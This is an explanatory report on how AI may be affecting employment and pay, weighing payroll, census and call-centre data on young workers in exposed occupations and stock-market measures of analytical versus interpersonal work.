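Since late 2022, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, including both software development and customer service. Base pay has changed little. Nobody has established how much of the fall AI caused, and no published study appears to estimate AI's effect on employment separately for analytical and interpersonal tasks. Stock prices do differ between the two kinds of work, but they reflect what investors expect for firms, which can profit from changes that hurt their employees.

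### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They used Eloundou and colleagues' scores to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

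They found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

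Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative decline in the November 2025 version of their paper. That figure isn't comparable with the 19% because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. On the simpler measure, the shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

The gap comes from weaker hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than elsewhere. Layoffs would have raised the rate at which they left. Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise report in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

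### Exposed jobs of both kinds

Software developers mostly do analytical work, while customer service representatives deal with people all day. Both occupations are in the most exposed fifth, and employment fell among young workers in both. The table shows some other large occupations in each group, sorted roughly by the kind of work they involve.

| Exposure | Mainly analytical | Mainly interpersonal |
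|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | Accountants, market research analysts | Receptionists, human resources specialists |
| Second-highest fifth | Financial analysts, civil engineers | Sales managers, personal financial advisors |
| Middle fifth | Chemists | Nurses, schoolteachers, mental health counsellors |
| Lowest two fifths | Few, if any | Childcare workers, health aides |

The 19% figure compares the fifths in the top two rows with the other three, so it mainly compares office work of both kinds with physical work, teaching and care. It can't show whether an office job is safer if it involves more contact with people. Customer service is also an imperfect example of interpersonal work, because much of it follows a script.

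Among jobs that people can do from home, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. The less exposed ones include marriage and family therapists, lawyers and sales managers, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as requiring human interaction. This mildly supports the idea that non-routine interpersonal work offers some protection, even when it doesn't require physical presence. But these occupations are only examples, and the researchers don't report separate results for them.

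### Uses that automate and uses that complement

The study also sorts occupations by how often people hand each one's tasks over to Claude (automation) and how often they work on them with Claude, learn from it or ask it to check their work (complementary use).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automation, complementary use and total use into one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. This association weakened steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear association with employment growth among young workers, but among workers in their forties, growth was about 2 percentage points higher per standard deviation.

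This distinction does not match the split between analytical and interpersonal work. In Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026, accountants, customer service representatives and sales managers were among the most automated occupations, while home health aides and mental health social workers were among the least. The results fit the idea that AI replaces beginners when firms can hand it a whole task. They are less informative about jobs in which people rarely use Claude, because a few conversations determine how those jobs are classified.

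### The nearest thing to a separate test

Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to comparing social and analytical work. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. A language model rated 7,514 job titles on each. Its instructions gave mathematics, programming and data analysis as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, persuasion and coaching as examples of tacit knowledge.

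Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. These results don't separate analytical from interpersonal work, because the instructions class creative thinking, complex problem solving and decision-making as tacit, along with interpersonal skills and mechanical and construction knowledge. An engineer who solves unfamiliar problems therefore scores high on tacit knowledge, much as a negotiator does. The result for codified knowledge is also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, though the result for tacit knowledge among older workers still holds.

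A direct test could use the task shares described earlier:

employment growth = constant + *b* × exposed analytical share + *c* × exposed interpersonal share + other factors

Each share is the part of a job that is both exposed to AI and of that kind. If *b* were more negative than *c*, exposure would be worse for employment when it falls on analytical tasks.

Even ADP's data might not be enough to answer the question. Young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If researchers split the occupations into two equal halves and estimated this gap in each, each estimate would have a standard error of about 5.1 points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 7.2. The two estimates would have to differ by roughly 14 points to be statistically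 distinguishable.

### The dispute over cause

AI-exposed occupations differ from others in many ways; for example, they employ more graduates and more of their work can be done remotely. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for such differences. It gives the gap in percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25 in two sets of firms.

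| Adjustment | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, makes little difference to the gap. But adjusting for education halves the gap among the firms observed since 2018 and leaves no statistically significant gap among the others.

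Which figure better estimates AI's effect depends on why graduates' jobs have done worse. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some reason other than AI, the smaller gap is the better estimate. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The two figures are best treated as a range.

Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work shrank. The two teams also defined junior workers differently, with Lambert and Schindler using role and Brynjolfsson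 and colleagues using age.

Employment in exposed occupations began falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT's release, which is another problem for the AI explanation. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after late 2022 and took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. A return to normal can't explain those 17 points, but some other long-running change might.

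Estimates that compare workers within the same firm have weakened. With the filters from the August 2025 version, the relative decline in the most exposed fifth is now about 5% instead of 11% and is no longer statistically significant. The decline in the second-highest fifth is still about 12%. Much of the change comes from better matching of jobs to exposure scores, so the exact size of any within-firm effect is uncertain.

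### Smaller effects in national data

The strongest evidence for a small effect comes from the American Community Survey, a large, nationally representative Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The comparable gap in ADP's data was 13.2 points, far outside that interval.

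The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's payroll data. They differ most on education, health and public administration. In ADP's data, employment in those sectors' most exposed occupations did 7 points worse than in the least exposed, but in the survey it did 25 points better.

The comparison is between occupations with high and low exposure scores within the sector, and the high scorers probably include many clerical workers, so it doesn't show that contact with patients and pupils protected these jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey also explain some of the difference, since the 25-point advantage falls to 11 points in an unweighted count of respondents.

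Other national evidence also points to a small overall effect. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This is consistent with a fall among young workers, who make up less than 10% of ADP's sample. The fall looks real in business services, technology and finance, but there is little evidence that the 19% figure applies to young workers across the economy.

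### Little change in pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between more and less exposed occupations, at any age. Hiring fewer beginners can raise average pay even if no one gets a raise, because the remaining workers are more experienced and better paid. The researchers therefore also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at young new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young new hires showed no clear relationship with exposure.

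The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and tips. This is a particular weakness for interpersonal work, because lower commissions could sharply reduce a salesperson's earnings without changing base pay.

Even complete pay data might show no clear pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that wages in an occupation may rise when technology takes over the easier tasks and fall when it takes over the tasks that need expertise. If AI answers simple billing questions, the customer service agents who remain may handle harder cases and earn more.

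### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because their workers spend nearly all their time talking to people, and AI can take over some of those conversations entirely. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

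The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office and administrative employment until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. A general slump in office jobs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes specific to call centres, such as companies moving customers to websites and apps.

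By contrast, contact centre employment appears to have grown in the Philippines. The country's contact centre association reported 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). The association expects slower growth in 2026, to about 1.73 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) also reports that the country's outsourcing revenue is still rising while job growth slows.

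Both sets of figures can be right. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3% fall would mean 530,000 fewer jobs. With 60,000 more jobs in the Philippines, the rest of the world would have lost 590,000. The Philippine total also covers business process work other than answering calls, so some of the growth may have come from that other work.

AI may help move jobs to the Philippines. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that easier communication across languages could similarly increase trade in labour. A company might then need fewer agents in total but hire more of them abroad.

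AI may have displaced some workers in the Philippines despite the growth there. As the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times, firms can cut some positions while adding others, and hiring might have been stronger without AI. In the trial described earlier, AI made support agents more productive, so the number of jobs depends on how much extra business lower costs bring in. US proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring, for reasons unrelated to AI.

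On balance, call centres show that constant contact with people doesn't protect a job when much of the conversation is predictable. They are much weaker evidence about negotiators or therapists.

### From AI use to stock prices

Unlike employment data, stock prices reflect what investors expect as well as what has already happened. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used stock prices to measure how occupations are linked to the growth of AI.

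The researchers began with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from January 2024 to April 2026. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and software developers are probably overrepresented among its customers. For each week, the researchers combined growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index of growth in AI use.

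Next, they measured how each listed company's share price moved with the index:

firm's return = constant + (AI exposure × growth in AI use) + (market exposure × market return) + unexplained part

Each regression covers 13 weeks, and the window moves forward one week at a time. With only 13 observations, a single estimate is very imprecise, but averaging many of them helps. The fifth of companies with the highest AI exposure later had returns 0.6 percentage points a week higher than the fifth with the lowest, which suggests that the estimates contain some information. Retail had the most positive exposure of any broad industry. Health had negative exposure, and technology's was close to zero on average.

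The third step gives each occupation an average of these values, weighted by the share of its workers in each industry. For example, if retail had an exposure of +0.10 and health care −0.05, an occupation with 80% of its workers in retail and 20% in health care would score (0.8 × 0.10) − (0.2 × 0.05), or +0.07. Any other occupation with the same mix of industries would get the same score, whatever tasks its workers do.

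Finally, Borri and colleagues regressed the occupation scores on the older measures of tasks and skills. All the variables are standardised, and each coefficient is estimated with the other measures held constant.

| Measures used | Interpersonal | Analytical |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues' task types | +0.16 | −0.17 |
| Deming's three main measures | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| Deming's ten detailed measures | +0.26 for interaction and communication | Negative for reasoning and for using information |

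In the most detailed regression, service tasks have a negative coefficient, so the result for interpersonal work doesn't extend to care.

### What a positive exposure means

A positive value means that shares of the firms employing these workers tend to do better than expected from the market's movement alone in weeks when AI use grows faster. It doesn't show whether AI is automating the work or whether the workers will benefit. A retailer's shares might rise because investors expect AI to bring in more customers for its sales staff to serve, or because they expect AI to replace those staff, and sales work would have a positive exposure in either case.

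Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may expect interpersonal tasks to become more valuable because they will be the bottleneck as AI automates other work. That is possible, but the method makes a simpler explanation hard to rule out. Retail has a positive exposure and employs many salespeople, so interactive tasks could get a positive coefficient just because those people work in retail. The scores also come only from listed companies, while many therapists and teachers are self-employed or work for charities or public bodies.

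The two main coefficients are also easy to overinterpret because analytical and interactive scores tend to rise together. If their correlation is 0.72, as Deming's data implied earlier, and we ignore the regression's other two measures, the correlation with exposure would be about +0.04 for interactive tasks alone (0.16 − 0.72 × 0.17) and about −0.05 for analytical tasks alone. Predicted exposure would barely change for an occupation one standard deviation higher on both. The coefficients therefore mainly describe jobs with an unusual balance between the two kinds of work.

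Across the regressions, the task and skill measures explain between 2% and 11% of the variation in stock-market exposure. The correlations between stock-market exposure and technical exposure scores, including those of Felten and of Eloundou and colleagues, are all below 0.08 in absolute value. Because the two kinds of measure agree so little, the positive coefficient for interactive tasks can't be used to confirm or refute the idea that such tasks are hard to automate. The lack of agreement doesn't show that either is wrong, since the technical scores estimate what AI can do and the market measure reflects firms' share prices.

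### Careers that start with analysis

Many people reach interpersonal jobs through analytical ones. A junior consultant may spend several years building spreadsheets before advising clients, and an accountant may later manage other accountants. Weak hiring for entry-level analytical jobs can therefore reduce the number of people who reach interpersonal ones, even if AI can't do any of the interpersonal work.

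Suppose a consulting firm hires 100 analysts a year, and 20 of them become client managers eight years later. If it hires 19% fewer analysts and promotes the same proportion, it will have about 16 new managers. To keep 20, it would have to promote about one analyst in four or recruit managers from elsewhere. The effect on managers' employment would not appear for eight years, so strong employment among experienced workers today is weak evidence that beginners can still move up into those jobs.

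The effect on individuals depends on their age. Current managers could gain if fewer people compete for their jobs later. New graduates could miss the analytical jobs in which people usually learn the business, and so lose access to interpersonal work that is still in demand. Firms could avoid some of this loss by training people directly for client work. Punongbayan recommends this approach for the Philippines, with employers offering paid apprenticeships if AI takes over beginners' simpler tasks.

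Interpersonal jobs can also be a first step into office work. Call centres have long served this purpose in poorer countries, but few former agents reach the better-paid jobs that are still growing. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of agents who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.
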